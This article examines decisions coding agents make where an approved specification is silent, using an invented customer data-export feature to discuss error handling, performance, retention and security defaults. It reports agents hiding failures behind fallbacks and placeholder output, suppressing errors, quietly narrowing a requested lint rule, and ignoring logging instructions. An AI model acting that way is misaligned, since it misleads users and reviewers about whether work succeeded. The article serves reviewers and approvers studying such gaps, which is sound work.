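# Consequential decisions that coding agents make where the specification is silent

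## What an approved specification leaves open

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work to complete a programming task. In spec-driven development, a common way to direct such an agent, a person approves a specification, or written description of what the software should do, and the agent writes the code from it. The agent has to decide many things the specification doesn't cover, such as what happens when something fails, how long the software keeps data, who can open a link and which outside libraries the program needs. Some of these decisions can hurt people or be hard to undo, and the person who approved the specification may never learn that there was a choice.

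### How spec-driven development works

Programmers wrote specifications long before coding agents existed, mostly for other people to consult. According to Breaux and Singhal (2026) in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, spec-driven development is new in that the agent uses the specification as its working input.

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the post that launched the open-source toolkit Spec Kit, divides the work into four phases. First, a person describes the goal in general terms, and the agent writes a detailed specification of who will use the software and what they will do with it. The person then names the preferred technologies and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan. In the third phase, the agent breaks the plan into small tasks that a developer can test one at a time. It writes the code in the fourth. A person is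 supposed to check each phase before the next begins. GitHub lists more than 96,000 stars (users' bookmarks) for Spec Kit and integrations with 30 coding agents. *Specs*, the documentation for Amazon's rival tool Kiro, describes nearly the same sequence, with one file each for requirements, design and tasks.

What a person has seen by the time they approve depends on which of these documents they are approving. In one of its standard workflows, Kiro generates the design only after the person has confirmed the requirements, and the choice of technology and the general approach to errors appear in the design. A product manager who signs off on the requirements has therefore seen only the failures that somebody thought to list there. Someone who also reads the design closely sees more, but Kiro does not require a close reading. According to Kiro's guide, typing "LGTM" (looks good to me) is enough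 to move on. The guide also warns that the implementation may differ slightly from the design.

Kiro also has a faster route, Quick Spec, which produces all three files without stopping for approval. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* offers a shorter path for smaller features that skips the step where the agent asks about unclear points. The guide also lists "Let the coding agent handle the implementation details" among its key principles. On all of these routes, the person approves the specification before the code exists, so any decision the agent makes while writing the code comes after the approval.

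### Why no specification settles everything

Advocates of spec-driven development usually begin with an example of a bad prompt. GitHub's is a request to add photo sharing to an app, which GitHub says leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, adds detail to the same request. Users can upload JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, the system stores them in a named cloud service and shrinks them to a set size, and only the uploader can delete a photo. Piskala considers this enough for the agent to generate code that matches the developer's intent. This version is certainly much better, but it doesn't specify who may view a photo, although the permissions model was among the first questions Piskala raised about the vague version.

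One could add a sentence about viewing, and another about what happens to the photos when a user closes the account. Hillel Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* explains that a specification corresponds to the set of programs that satisfy it. A request for "a tool to convert miles to kilometers" could be met by a phone app, a command-line script or a website. Adding that it should be a text box on a website rules out most of these programs but still leaves open whether the conversion factor is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. Each added requirement shrinks the set, or in Wayne's term refines the specification. In symbols, if P(S) is the set of programs that satisfy S, then S₂ refines S₁ when P(S₂) lies inside P(S₁).

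A specification that settled everything would allow exactly one program. Whoever wrote it would have to make every decision in that program, so the specification would be the program in another notation. Some of the freedom a specification leaves is welcome. For example, Microsoft (2025) suggests having an agent build the same component from one specification in both Rust and Go to compare their speed.

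People disagree about how close a useful specification has to come to that limit. Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the programming blog Haskell for all, argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very like it. The evidence is Symphony, a program for coordinating agents that OpenAI published with a specification from which others could rebuild it. The specification already contains lists of database fields, formulas for retry delays and stretches of pseudocode, and is a sixth as long as the accompanying code. When Gonzalez had the agent Claude Code build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs and then made no progress on a trivial test task. This was a single attempt in March 2026, and newer agents may well follow the document more faithfully, but they would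 still have to choose wherever it gives no instruction. Livshits's *The Specification Spectrum* reports a similar burden for specifications written in mathematical logic, which for a messy real-world application are often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

Wayne replies that nobody needs the complete document. A specification is sufficient when the person who wrote it would be happy with any program in the set, provided the builder made a good-faith attempt. This seems the right standard for an approver, but it is hard to know when a specification meets it, because the approver has to imagine programs that do not exist yet and notice which would be unwelcome. Breaux and Singhal identify the obstacle as tacit knowledge, which people leave out because they do not realise they have it or cannot put it into words. The agent is poorly placed to supply this knowledge, since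 needs that nobody wrote down are unlikely to be in its training data.

### The running example: a data export

The following invented feature serves as the example from here on. A company wants its customers to be able to take their data away with them, and a product manager approves this specification:

> A signed-in customer can request an export of their account data. The system emails a download link when the file is ready.

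The two sentences name a user, an action and a result, and a tester could check all three. But suppose the account data sits in three places: the customer's profile, the order history, and support messages held by an outside provider. An agent that builds the export then has to settle at least the five questions below. Each is a decision point, meaning that the agent has to choose between at least two answers that fit the approved text.

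| Decision point | Two answers that fit the specification | What would reveal the agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One data source fails | Abort the export; send a file without that data | An export requested while the support provider is down |
| Where the job runs | In the background; while the customer's browser waits | An export of a very large account |
| How long the file is kept | Seven days; indefinitely | Looking in storage some weeks later |
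| Who can use the link | Only the signed-in customer; anyone who has it | Opening the link in a browser that is not signed in |
| What builds the archive | A library already in the project; a newly installed one | Reading the project's list of dependencies |

The wording suggests some answers without requiring them. "When the file is ready" suggests a background job, but a program that makes the browser wait and then sends the email also satisfies the sentence. "Signed-in" applies to requesting the export, and neither sentence extends it to the download, although many readers will assume that the download also requires signing in.

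If the five answers are independent and each has at least two options, the product manager has approved at least 32 different versions of this feature. This is an old problem. Joel on Software's *Painless Functional Specifications* (2000) works through the error cases of a login page, such as an invalid email address or a wrong password, in deliberately excessive detail, because each case is a decision somebody has to make.

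### What counts as an unspecified decision

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, a paper about a tool that reports the assumptions behind generated code, offers a definition that helps to make this exact. Take a prompt *p* and the code *c* that a model writes from it. An implicit assumption is a proposition that meets three conditions:

1. *p* does not state it.
2. *c* behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy *p* but would produce meaningfully different code.

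Here, two versions are "meaningfully different" if their observable behaviour differs on at least one input that *p* does not exclude.

Wu's main example is a prompt for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical answer is fewer than a dozen lines long and contains five choices that nobody asked for. For example, it stores passwords with MD5, an outdated and weak method, and keeps sessions in memory, where a restart erases them. Such code can pass its tests and still go against what the developer wanted, a defect Wu calls "working-but-wrong". In a benchmark of 180 ambiguous programming tasks, every piece of generated code contained at least two implicit assumptions, and the average was 3.8. Those tasks are small, so a whole feature presumably contains many more.

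If *p* is the approved specification, the failed data source fits the definition. The specification doesn't cover the failure, but the code has to do something, so an export requested during the outage produces either an error or an incomplete file. The large account and the browser without a sign-in are also inputs on which two acceptable programs behave differently, though someone has to think of trying them.

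Retention fits less well, because the customer gets the same email and the same archive whether the system deletes the file after a week or never. Counting the passage of time as part of the input would expose the difference if the link worked for as long as the file existed, but not if the link expired after a week in both versions and only one of them also deleted the file from storage. No customer request could then tell the two apart, even though the company running the other version would be accumulating copies of its customers' personal data. The second condition is also harder to apply here. Indefinite retention usually happens because the agent wrote no deletion code, so the code behaves as if the file should stay forever, but a reviewer has no line to point at.

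The difficulty is greater with dependencies. Two libraries can build equivalent archives from every set of files yet differ in who maintains them, how they are licensed, and what the next version will contain. Livshits notes that developers who adopt a library make many unwritten assumptions about how it behaves, and that an update can break those assumptions within hours or days.

Two of Wu's examples fit the third condition poorly. The paper treats MD5 and the stronger method bcrypt as observably different because they turn the same password into different strings, but a user logging in would not see that difference unless they could look into the database. It also lists choosing a faster algorithm over a slower one as an assumption in a short function that finds two numbers with a given sum, though the algorithms may differ only in running time and memory. The sensible fix is to widen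 the third condition so that an alternative counts as different if it changes the program's output, what the system stores, what resources it needs to run, which outside software it relies on, or who can reach the data.

With that change, the definition covers all five rows of the table. An unspecified decision is the agent's answer to a decision point that the approved specification does not address. If the agent doesn't tell anyone its answer, the decision is also silent. For example, an agent that writes "exports are deleted after 30 days" in its plan has made an unspecified decision but not a silent one. A person who reads and accepts that line settles the decision.

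### Ambiguity, violations and unrequested work

Three other problems produce similar complaints ("that isn't what I wanted") and call for different repairs.

An ambiguous sentence addresses the question but has more than one possible reading. "Account data" might mean the profile alone or everything the company holds about the customer. Wu's definition groups ambiguity with omission because a model has to guess in both cases. Separating them is more useful to an approver, as Breaux and Singhal do when they list ambiguities, inconsistencies and omissions as different defects. A careful reader can spot "account data" and reword it, but won't find a doubtful phrase about retention because the specification doesn't mention it.

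Code violates a requirement when the specification gives the answer and the code departs from it. If the export never triggers an email, or if one customer can request another's data, the agent has made a mistake. Piskala's rule is to fix the code when it fails to meet a valid specification, and to update the specification when it was wrong or incomplete. An approver who treats a gap as a violation will correct this version of the code but leave the gap in the specification for the next one. This matters most for teams that regenerate code from the specification instead of editing it. Language models can produce different code from the same text, so the file that lasted seven days in one version may last forever in the next.

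An agent does unrequested work when it adds something that doesn't resolve any question the task raised, such as an administrators' page listing every customer's exports. Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift* describes a real case in which a designer asked an AI assistant for a simple lint rule, a check that flags a certain pattern in code. The assistant built an elaborate filtering system around the rule, which quietly suppressed some of the findings. The designer discovered this only because they noticed an unfamiliar constant as the code went by. The categories can overlap, as they did here, where the extra work also violated the request because the designer had asked for broad detection and got narrow detection.

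### Which decisions are consequential

Most unspecified decisions don't need anyone's attention. The agent has to name the archive file and word the email, and anyone who dislikes the result can change it in a minute. A decision is consequential if a wrong choice would be hard to reverse or would harm someone, however likely the agent is to choose correctly.

How hard a decision is to reverse depends on more than the work of editing the code. Moving the export into the background later means rewriting how the system handles the request, which is tedious but has no lasting effects once it's done. Restricting the download link to signed-in customers might take only a few lines, but it won't recall a file that a stranger has already downloaded. The harm can also depend on the direction of the error. If the system deletes export files too early, the customer can request another, since the company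 still holds the original data. If it keeps them too long, every old file is one more copy that an intruder could take. In its *Data Retention Guidelines for Feature Development*, GitLab asks its developers to consider the life cycle of data from the outset of a feature, partly because the company has to pay for storage and backups.

Who bears the harm matters because it is often someone other than the approver. The product manager may be content with an export link that works for anyone, because it makes demonstrations smoother and reduces support calls. The specification would then be sufficient by Wayne's test. But the customer whose order history reaches a stranger through a forwarded email had no part in that judgement and would have disagreed with it.

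## Error handling, performance and data retention

AssumptionMiner, Wu's tool for reporting the assumptions behind generated code, sorts them into six categories. The table shows how many of the benchmark's 180 programming tasks led to at least one assumption in each.

| Category | A question it covers | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Can the function count on a list that isn't empty? | 86% |
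| Error policy | Does a failed search raise an error or return an empty list? | 81% |
| Performance | Does the code scan the whole list or build an index? | 76% |
| Data format | Does the function return a position or a value? | 75% |
| Persistence | Do login sessions live in memory or in a database? | 4% |
| Security | Which method protects stored passwords? | 3% |

These shares depend on the tasks, so an approver who used them as a ranking would wrongly leave storage and security until last. Of the 180 tasks, 150 come from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises, and the average answer in the benchmark is less than 11 lines long. A function that sorts a list stores no data and needs no access control, so all the assumptions about persistence and security came from the other 30 tasks, which Wu added partly to test these two categories. Within the 30, roughly a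 quarter involve persistence and a sixth involve security. The data export involves both, because it stores a file and emails a link to it.

Validation and format matter less for the export because the only input is a request from a signed-in customer, and a customer who can't open the file will complain. But months may pass before anyone complains about a missing part of the archive, a slow query or an old file in storage.

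### Error handling

Suppose the export is half finished when the provider that holds the support messages stops responding. The code has five common options:

- raise an error, which stops the current step and hands the problem to the code that asked for it
- return an empty value, such as a list with no messages in it
- retry the request after a pause
- fall back to a substitute, such as a copy of the messages from last month
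- log the failure, which means writing a line to a record that developers can read, and continue with the rest of the export.

Most ways of handling an error lead to further decisions. For example, a background job might export data and email the customer. If the surrounding code does nothing with an error, the job stops and the customer never gets the email. Retrying gets the export through a short outage, but somebody has to choose how many attempts to allow and how long to wait between them. If a retry repeats the whole job after the email has gone out, the customer gets a second email. Logging the error helps only if somebody reads the log.

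Returning an empty value looks harmless and takes very little code:

```python
def get_support_messages(customer_id):
    try:
        return support_api.fetch(customer_id)
    except Exception:
        return []
```

The `except Exception` line catches almost any failure, from an outage to a programming mistake, and the last line replaces it with an empty list. The program also gets an empty list for a customer who has never contacted support, so it can't distinguish the two cases. It puts an empty messages file in the archive, emails the link and reports success. A customer who has written to support for four years opens the file and concludes that the company kept none of their messages.

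Wu's function for finding two numbers with a given sum also returns an empty list when there is no such pair. The empty list is correct in that case, but in the export the program had not determined whether there were any messages.

Some fallbacks are harmless. A website that shows a customer's initials when their photo fails to load misleads nobody, because people can see that the initials aren't the photo. A fallback causes problems when people can't tell the substitute from what it replaces.

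DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found that coding agents repeatedly put code that runs ahead of code that is correct, and suppress errors that users ought to see. This was one of three main findings from tests that ran up to November 2025, in which the researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit). They developed each application through repeated requests, tried out its most important features and recorded everything that went wrong, from small display bugs to crashes. They then grouped hundreds of failures into nine patterns.

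Two of their examples come from a journal app with a button for an AI-written summary. In one, the request failed and the code wrote the error to the browser's developer console, where ordinary users never look, while the screen went on showing "Generating…". In the other, the agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the request could not succeed, and the user saw a prewritten summary that began "Today was a good day…". The stuck message at least suggests a problem, but a user who had a good day could mistake the prewritten summary for a real one.

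DAPLab doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so an approver can't use the study to estimate what share of features will hide an error. The models are also nearly a year old. But practitioners describe the same habit, including Sean Goedecke, who reports it from Claude Code, Codex and Copilot in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*. One of his examples is a program that groups the pages of a wiki by topic. A developer might choose the Louvain method, a technique for finding clusters, and an agent will usually add a simpler path in case that method fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. The wiki ends up with groups either way, so a developer who is trying out the method may unknowingly be looking at the fallback's results.

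Goedecke guesses that the habit comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed. This is plausible, but Goedecke offers no test of it.

An agent can also add a fallback to clear an error message. Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, describes adding a feature to a Mac application that requests data from a server, with or without an access token. The agent had written functions that always required a token, so the compiler rejected the code that called them. When Doernenburg pasted in the error message, the agent added `?? ""`, which in Swift means "if there is no token, use an empty string". The code compiled and more or less worked, but an empty string now represented a missing token, and every call to the function needed the same addition.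 The right fix was to add one question mark to the function's declaration so that it accepted a missing token. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Doernenburg got better code from a later model, though it still needed careful oversight.

OpenAI tries to suppress the habit through the starter prompt in its *Codex Prompting Guide*, which forbids broad error catching and "success-shaped fallbacks" and tells the agent to surface errors explicitly. The prompt also tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and not to stop for clarification unless it is truly blocked. An agent that followed both instructions would not hide the outage behind an empty list, but it would still decide without asking whether to cancel the export or send a partial one.

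Agents don't always obey such instructions either. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents submitted to 81 open-source projects. When instructions asked for logging, the agents failed to comply 67% of the time. Such instructions were rare, so the figure comes from a small part of the sample, but it is a reason not to rely on an instruction like "log all failures" as a safeguard.

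Reviewers can find most of these decisions in the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. They are easy to skip, because they take up so little room. In the 30 tasks that Wu added, two thirds of the code locations linked to assumptions were a single line. The following deserve a second look:

- `except` or `catch` followed by `pass`, `continue`, a log line or an empty return value
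- an expression that supplies a substitute, such as `?? ""`, `|| []` or `.get("total", 0)`
- sample data or a prewritten message where the program should be fetching something
- a number of retries, or a pause between them.

Leaving out error handling near a call to an outside service is also a choice, since any failure then passes to the calling code. Tests are a poor substitute for reading these lines, because error handling is the part of agents' code that tests most consistently leave unexecuted (Moran, *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, 2026).

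The code could handle the export's partial failure in at least two defensible ways. It could retry for an hour, then cancel the export and email the customer to say so, or it could send what it has and note in the email and the archive that the support messages are missing. A customer moving to a competitor may want the order history today, while one preparing a complaint may need the messages most. With either approach, the code has to distinguish "no messages" from "could not fetch the messages", which the five-line function above cannot do.

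### Performance

A difference in running time may go unnoticed until the amount of data grows. Suppose the export code fetches a customer's list of orders and then queries the database separately for each order's items, at 2 milliseconds per query. It could instead fetch the items for up to 500 orders at once, at 20 milliseconds per query. With these invented figures, the two versions compare as follows.

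| Account | Orders | One query per order | One query per 500 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test account | 20 | 0.04 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Typical customer | 200 | 0.4 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Largest business customer | 40,000 | 80 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

On the test account, nobody would notice a difference of 20 milliseconds, and both versions pass every test. But one query per order takes 2*n* milliseconds for *n* orders. If the web server times out any request after 30 seconds, the export works for customers with up to 15,000 orders and fails for the company's biggest customers, who have more. Anyone who clicks again after an error page may start another 80-second run. *Performance Antipatterns* (2026) describes this general problem, in which code seems to have a negligible effect on performance in limited testing but becomes more harmful as the data grows.

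The failure depends on a second choice, making the customer's browser wait for the export. If the export runs in the background, the largest customer gets the email after a minute and a half, an acceptable delay. The slow query still puts unnecessary load on the database, but it no longer breaks the feature. A reviewer therefore can't judge the query without knowing where the export runs.

AI-generated code usually lacked background processing unless somebody specified it, according to Shuvo, Islam and colleagues (2026) in *Context Before Code*. The paper is a retrospective account of two systems that a small team at Tampere University built with AI-generated code. One system answers questions about uploaded documents. The first version of its upload code prepared each document for searching while the user waited, so large uploads took a long time to respond. The other system was a learning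 platform, and the generated code also updated its memory while the user waited. The developers moved both jobs to the background by hand. The learning platform's case shows more than a gap in the specification, because the team's written requirements called for background processing.

#### Scans and caches

Time grows faster still when code scans a whole list once for every item in it. Lengthening the list from 20 items to 2,000 raises the maximum number of comparisons from 400 to 4 million. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the open-source scheduling program Cal.com. Its function for finding free appointments had one loop inside another and took about 6 seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges. A coding agent, Devin, replaced the inner loop with a faster lookup and reported a time of about 70 milliseconds.

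Qi and colleagues classified 1,262 performance fixes by agents, including the Cal.com repair. Repeated computation and redundant data processing caused 44% of the problems, and the most common remedy was a cache, which stores a result so that the program can use it again. An agent that adds a cache must also decide how long to reuse a result and how to look it up. If the export code reuses an archive for a day, a customer who places an order and then asks for a new export gets a file without that order. If the code looks up stored archives by date alone, the second customer to ask on a given day receives the first customer's data.

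Agents also propose unnecessary caches. Doernenburg's agent suggested one and could not explain why. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found that performance pull requests rarely quantify trade-offs, so their text may not help a reviewer weigh those trade-offs. Maintainers can also merge flawed fixes. When Qi and colleagues ran 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 14 of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover.

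#### Page sizes and timeouts

An agent that writes code to read many records has to decide how many to fetch at once. One query in *Indaleko* (2026), a paper on a personal search index, matched about 1.5 million documents. It took 0.010 seconds with a limit on the number of results and 46 seconds without one. Each time comes from a single run.

A program that fetches records in pages also needs a way to reach the next page. It can tell the database to skip, say, the first 40,000 records, which the database still has to step through, or to continue from the last record it returned. *An Edge-First Multimodal Asset Management Studio and Retrieval Engine* (2026) compares the two methods on pages deep in a collection. Continuing from the last record was 15.3 times faster in a collection of 10,000 records and 126.4 times faster in one of 50,000. A test on a few hundred records would probably show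 very little difference.

Paging can also affect correctness. If the support provider returns messages 100 at a time and the agent's code reads only the first page, any customer with more than 100 messages gets an export containing only 100 of them, and no error occurs.

A program can fail if its timeout, the limit on how long it waits for a reply, is missing or too short. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that requests to hosted language models can hang indefinitely if the developer sets no timeout or retry limit, and the same could happen with the support provider. A timeout that is too short, say five seconds, may cut off only the customers with the longest message histories. The function that returns an empty list would then give those customers an empty messages file.

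Signs of a performance decision in a diff include a database query or network request inside a loop, a nested loop, a new store such as `cache = {}`, and a number attached to a word like `limit`, `offset`, `timeout` or `batch_size`. A reviewer also has to look for what the diff lacks. A query with no limit or a request with no timeout is easy to miss, and if a long job is never queued for background workers, the customer is probably waiting for it.

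Running the export in the background is better for any company with large accounts, but it leaves questions open. If the server restarts halfway through, the job might start again or disappear. If a customer clicks three times, the system might build one archive or three. Extra archives waste some computing time, and each is another copy of the customer's personal data that somebody has to delete.

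### Data retention

Even if the agent writes code to delete each archive after seven days, data from the export can survive in at least four places.

Copies of the customer's data can remain in temporary files, logs and backups. The job might save the profile, orders and messages as separate files before combining them, and delete those files as its last step. If it crashes before then, they stay on the server. A log line that an agent added for debugging may contain the customer's messages or the download link. If the company keeps nightly backups for 90 days, a copy of an archive that is deleted after seven days can last until about day 97.

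The fourth possibility is that the deletion leaves the export file in storage. Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it, whereas hard deletion erases it. Soft deletion makes sense for customer accounts, because people delete things by mistake and want them back. It has little use for an export file that the company can rebuild in minutes. But an agent may use soft deletion anyway because it finds it elsewhere in the project, and the file then disappears from the customer's screen but stays in storage. The code can also delete the database record that points to the file but not the file itself, which makes the file harder to find.

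#### What the GDPR asks

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits how long companies subject to it may keep personal data. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, reproduces the text of Article 5. The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) allows a company to keep personal data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary for the purposes" of the processing. The company may keep it longer only for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, and only with suitable safeguards.

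The article doesn't set a number of days. A company has to start from the purpose of the archive, which here is to give customers a copy of their data. A week gives most people time to download a file, and a company could defend a longer period if it had evidence that its customers are slower. Keeping the archive forever would be hard to justify, since the company still has the original data.

The first paragraph of Article 25 requires a company to take suitable data protection measures both when it decides how to process data and during the processing. The second requires that, by default, the company process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. This covers the amount of data, the extent of the processing, how long the company stores the data and who can access it. A "delete my export" button therefore isn't enough to satisfy Article 25 if archives stay in storage indefinitely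 unless someone presses it. The company has these duties whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

#### What agents do about retention

No study seems to have measured how often coding agents set a retention period, clean up temporary files or choose soft deletion when the specification doesn't mention them. Wu's benchmark contains only eight persistence assumptions, and the category mostly concerns where and how a program stores data. None of DAPLab's nine patterns is about retention.

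The closest evidence comes from Android apps. In *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, Liao and Xing (2026) inspected 1,114 open-source apps and identified ten situations in which code can handle more personal data than it needs. Three relate to retention: keeping stored data past its use, backing up data without limits, and writing sensitive information to logs. The others include asking for unnecessary permissions and sending data to outside services.

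The researchers then gave 30 programming scenarios to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the coding tool Cursor, which each produced between 46 and 59 risky instances. When the researchers supplied their own 31 coding guidelines, the number fell to zero for all four. The totals cover everything from permissions to deletion, so they don't give a separate rate for retention. They do suggest that models handle personal data loosely without such rules, and that specific written rules help a great deal. It is unclear how far this applies to a web service, where the copies sit on the company's servers. The guidelines also covered the same kinds of risk as the test, so they may help less with other risks.

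Reviewers have a harder time with retention than with the other two kinds of decision, because keeping data forever requires no code. These two lines could appear in the export:

```python
storage.upload("exports/8841.zip", archive)
link = storage.signed_link("exports/8841.zip", expires_in=604800)
```

The number is seven days in seconds and applies only to the link, though a quick reader might mistake it for the file's retention period. Neither line deletes the file.

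Some retention decisions leave visible signs, such as `deleted_at`, `expires_at`, a temporary directory, or a log call that prints a whole customer record. To find the others, a reviewer can check whether each line that writes data has matching code that removes it. That code may be outside the diff, for example in a storage setting that deletes old files automatically, so a reviewer who finds no deletion has reason to ask the team that runs the storage. Automated readers also make mistakes. Wu reports that AssumptionMiner missed a decision to keep user records only in memory, which appeared in the code as `users = {}`. In another case, it claimed that login tokens expired after an hour when the code contained no expiry.

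A usable policy for the export would be to delete the archive seven days after the email goes out, remove the temporary files even when the job fails, keep customer data and download links out of the logs, and exclude the export folder from backups. The company loses very little by excluding the folder, since a customer who loses a file can request another. The policy should also cover how the deletion job handles its own errors. If the job catches them and continues, a change to the storage password could stop every deletion while new exports keep working.

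## Security defaults and the choice of dependencies

Deleting the export archive after a week limits how long a stranger could download it, but the agent still has to decide who can open the link during that week. It also has to decide which outside code, if any, to use to build the archive. Either decision can expose customers' data even when the feature appears to work.

### What agents do about security when nobody asks

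Few of the tasks in Wu's benchmark involve security, so it offers little evidence here. Three tests from 2026 offer more because agents had to build whole web applications.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) the same six requests, covering logins, file uploads, search, an admin area, messages from an outside service and production settings. Each agent built the application three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, a JavaScript one. The researchers ran 33 checks on each of the 12 builds. Twenty-five of the checks tested what the requests had asked for, and eight tested protections that the requests never mentioned.

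Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, asked five combinations of tool and model to write a small login application. Their basic prompt requested "production-ready" code but did not mention security. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) build six applications twice, first from specifications that left out security and then from the same specifications with a section of security requirements added.

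All three tests are small, so their counts are better evidence of habits than of rates.

#### Password hashing

An application should store a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is impractical to reverse. A thief who copies the database then has to guess passwords and hash each guess. Good password-hashing functions are deliberately slow, so trying many guesses takes a long time. They also mix in a random value called a salt, so that two customers with the same password have different hashes.

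Agents often choose a suitable password-hashing function. Claude Code installed the bcrypt library in all six of its builds for Ong and Vikati, while Codex used suitable functions that come with Python and Node.js. Four of the five tools that Singh and colleagues tested also chose a suitable function. The fifth, Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, used SHA, a family of hashes too fast for passwords.

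But three of the six applications that Andročec generated without security requirements stored passwords as plain text, even though the model was newer than the one that always chose bcrypt. The requests and codebases differed, so it is hard to say why. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports a similar mixture across a set of tools that includes older ones. It also reports that many of the programs that hashed passwords left out the salt unless the prompt asked for one.

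A good hash also does little to protect a customer whose password is easy to guess. In nine of the 12 builds that Ong and Vikati tested, a new user could register with the password "a".

#### Token expiry

After a customer signs in, the application gives the browser a token or a session cookie to send with later requests. Anyone who copies it can act as that customer until it expires.

Singh and colleagues tested five tools. With the basic prompt, two set a maximum session length, and none ended a session after inactivity. When the researchers added guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, all five set a maximum, but some chose 12 hours and others 30 days. The guidance gives different limits for three levels of assurance, and the prompt did not specify a level. A request to follow a security standard can therefore still leave the agent to choose an important limit.

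#### Access checks and separation between customers

An endpoint is an address where an application accepts a particular kind of request, such as `/exports/8841` for downloading export number 8841. The code behind it usually has to check that the user is signed in, that their role allows the action, and that the record belongs to them. A developer can easily overlook a missing check, because a signed-in developer who requests their own data gets the right result with or without it.

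Missing access checks are common in applications built mainly by prompting an AI. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found broken access control in 64% of the applications it examined. This was the largest category, accounting for 339 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities. One application that Andročec generated without security requirements let anyone read the administrators' logs without signing in.

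Agents did better when the request contained the rule. Ong and Vikati specified that users should see only their own records and that only administrators should be able to enter the administrators' area. Codex passed every check on the administrators' area, and Claude Code passed 94% of them. These checks measured whether the agents followed instructions, so they can't show what the agents would have done without them.

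Shuvo and colleagues report that the generated code usually lacked isolation rules and role checks unless somebody specified them. Their learning platform kept several organisations' projects in one deployment, and early endpoints queried the database without filtering by project, so a user might have reached another project's data. The developers added the filter by hand, then created several organisations and tried to get from one into another, both through the interface and by calling the endpoints directly.

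"Usually" is a small team's judgement about two systems, not a measured rate. The team had documented isolation as a requirement before development began. Writing the rule down helps, but the generated code still ignored such constraints often enough that the developers had to check whether it followed them.

For the export, the difference between the safe and unsafe versions could be one condition in a database query:

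```python
# finds any customer's export
db.find(Export, id=export_id)

# finds the export only if it belongs to this customer
db.find(Export, id=export_id, customer_id=user.id)
```

With the first version, a signed-in customer who changes 8841 to 8842 in the address may receive somebody else's orders and messages.

#### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests someone can make in a given time. Without one on the login page, an attacker can try passwords as fast as the server answers. Ong and Vikati sent 20 failed logins in quick succession to each of the 12 builds, and none slowed down or refused further attempts. With the basic prompt, none of the five tools Singh and colleagues tested produced code that locked an account after repeated failures.

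Ong and Vikati point out that many companies enforce rate limits in a gateway in front of the application, so their absence from the code does not always leave a gap. An approver has to ask whoever runs the gateway about the particular endpoint, because a limit on logins would not stop a script from requesting an export every second, which would produce 86,400 archives of the same customer's data in a day.

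#### Secrets

Secrets include a database password, the access key for an outside provider, and the key an application uses to sign its tokens. In outline, the server issues a signed token by writing down who the user is, computing a signature from that text and the secret key, and sending both the text and the signature to the browser. When the browser returns the token, the server recomputes the signature and accepts the token if the signatures match.

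If the agent writes the key into the source code, anyone who can read the code can make a valid token for any user. This caused the only two findings that Andročec rated Critical. One let an attacker take over any account in a task manager, and the other let an attacker pose as the administrator of a dashboard.

By contrast, automated scanners found no secrets in the code of the 12 builds that Ong and Vikati examined. But their requests had told the agents to read the signing key from an environment variable, a setting kept outside the code, so the scan is weak evidence of where an agent would put the key if left to choose.

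#### Requests and frameworks

Agents can usually produce safer code when asked for it in enough detail. In Andročec's test, the added section required, among other things, permission checks for each user, hashed passwords, tokens that expire and secrets kept out of the code. Confirmed weaknesses fell from 51 to 24, and those rated Critical or High fell from 13 to zero. Each version came from a single run, so part of the difference may be chance, although the number of weaknesses fell in all six applications.

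Singh and colleagues found that adding only the word "secure" to the prompt brought modest and inconsistent improvements. The NIST guidance helped more, and results were best when the researchers also told each tool to compare its own code with the guidance and fix the gaps.

The choice of framework also affects how many requirements a build meets. In Ong and Vikati's tests, builds that used FastAPI met between 92% and 96% of the stated requirements, while those that used Next.js averaged 73% to 75%. About half of the gap came from six checks that FastAPI's built-in features satisfied. An approver who accepts a framework in a technical plan is therefore also accepting some of its security defaults and deciding how much the agent will have to write itself.

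Scanners that read code without running it missed nearly all of this, because they look for known dangerous patterns and a missing protection doesn't create one. Several of them reported nothing on the 12 builds, although none of the builds had a rate limit.

### Who can open the export link

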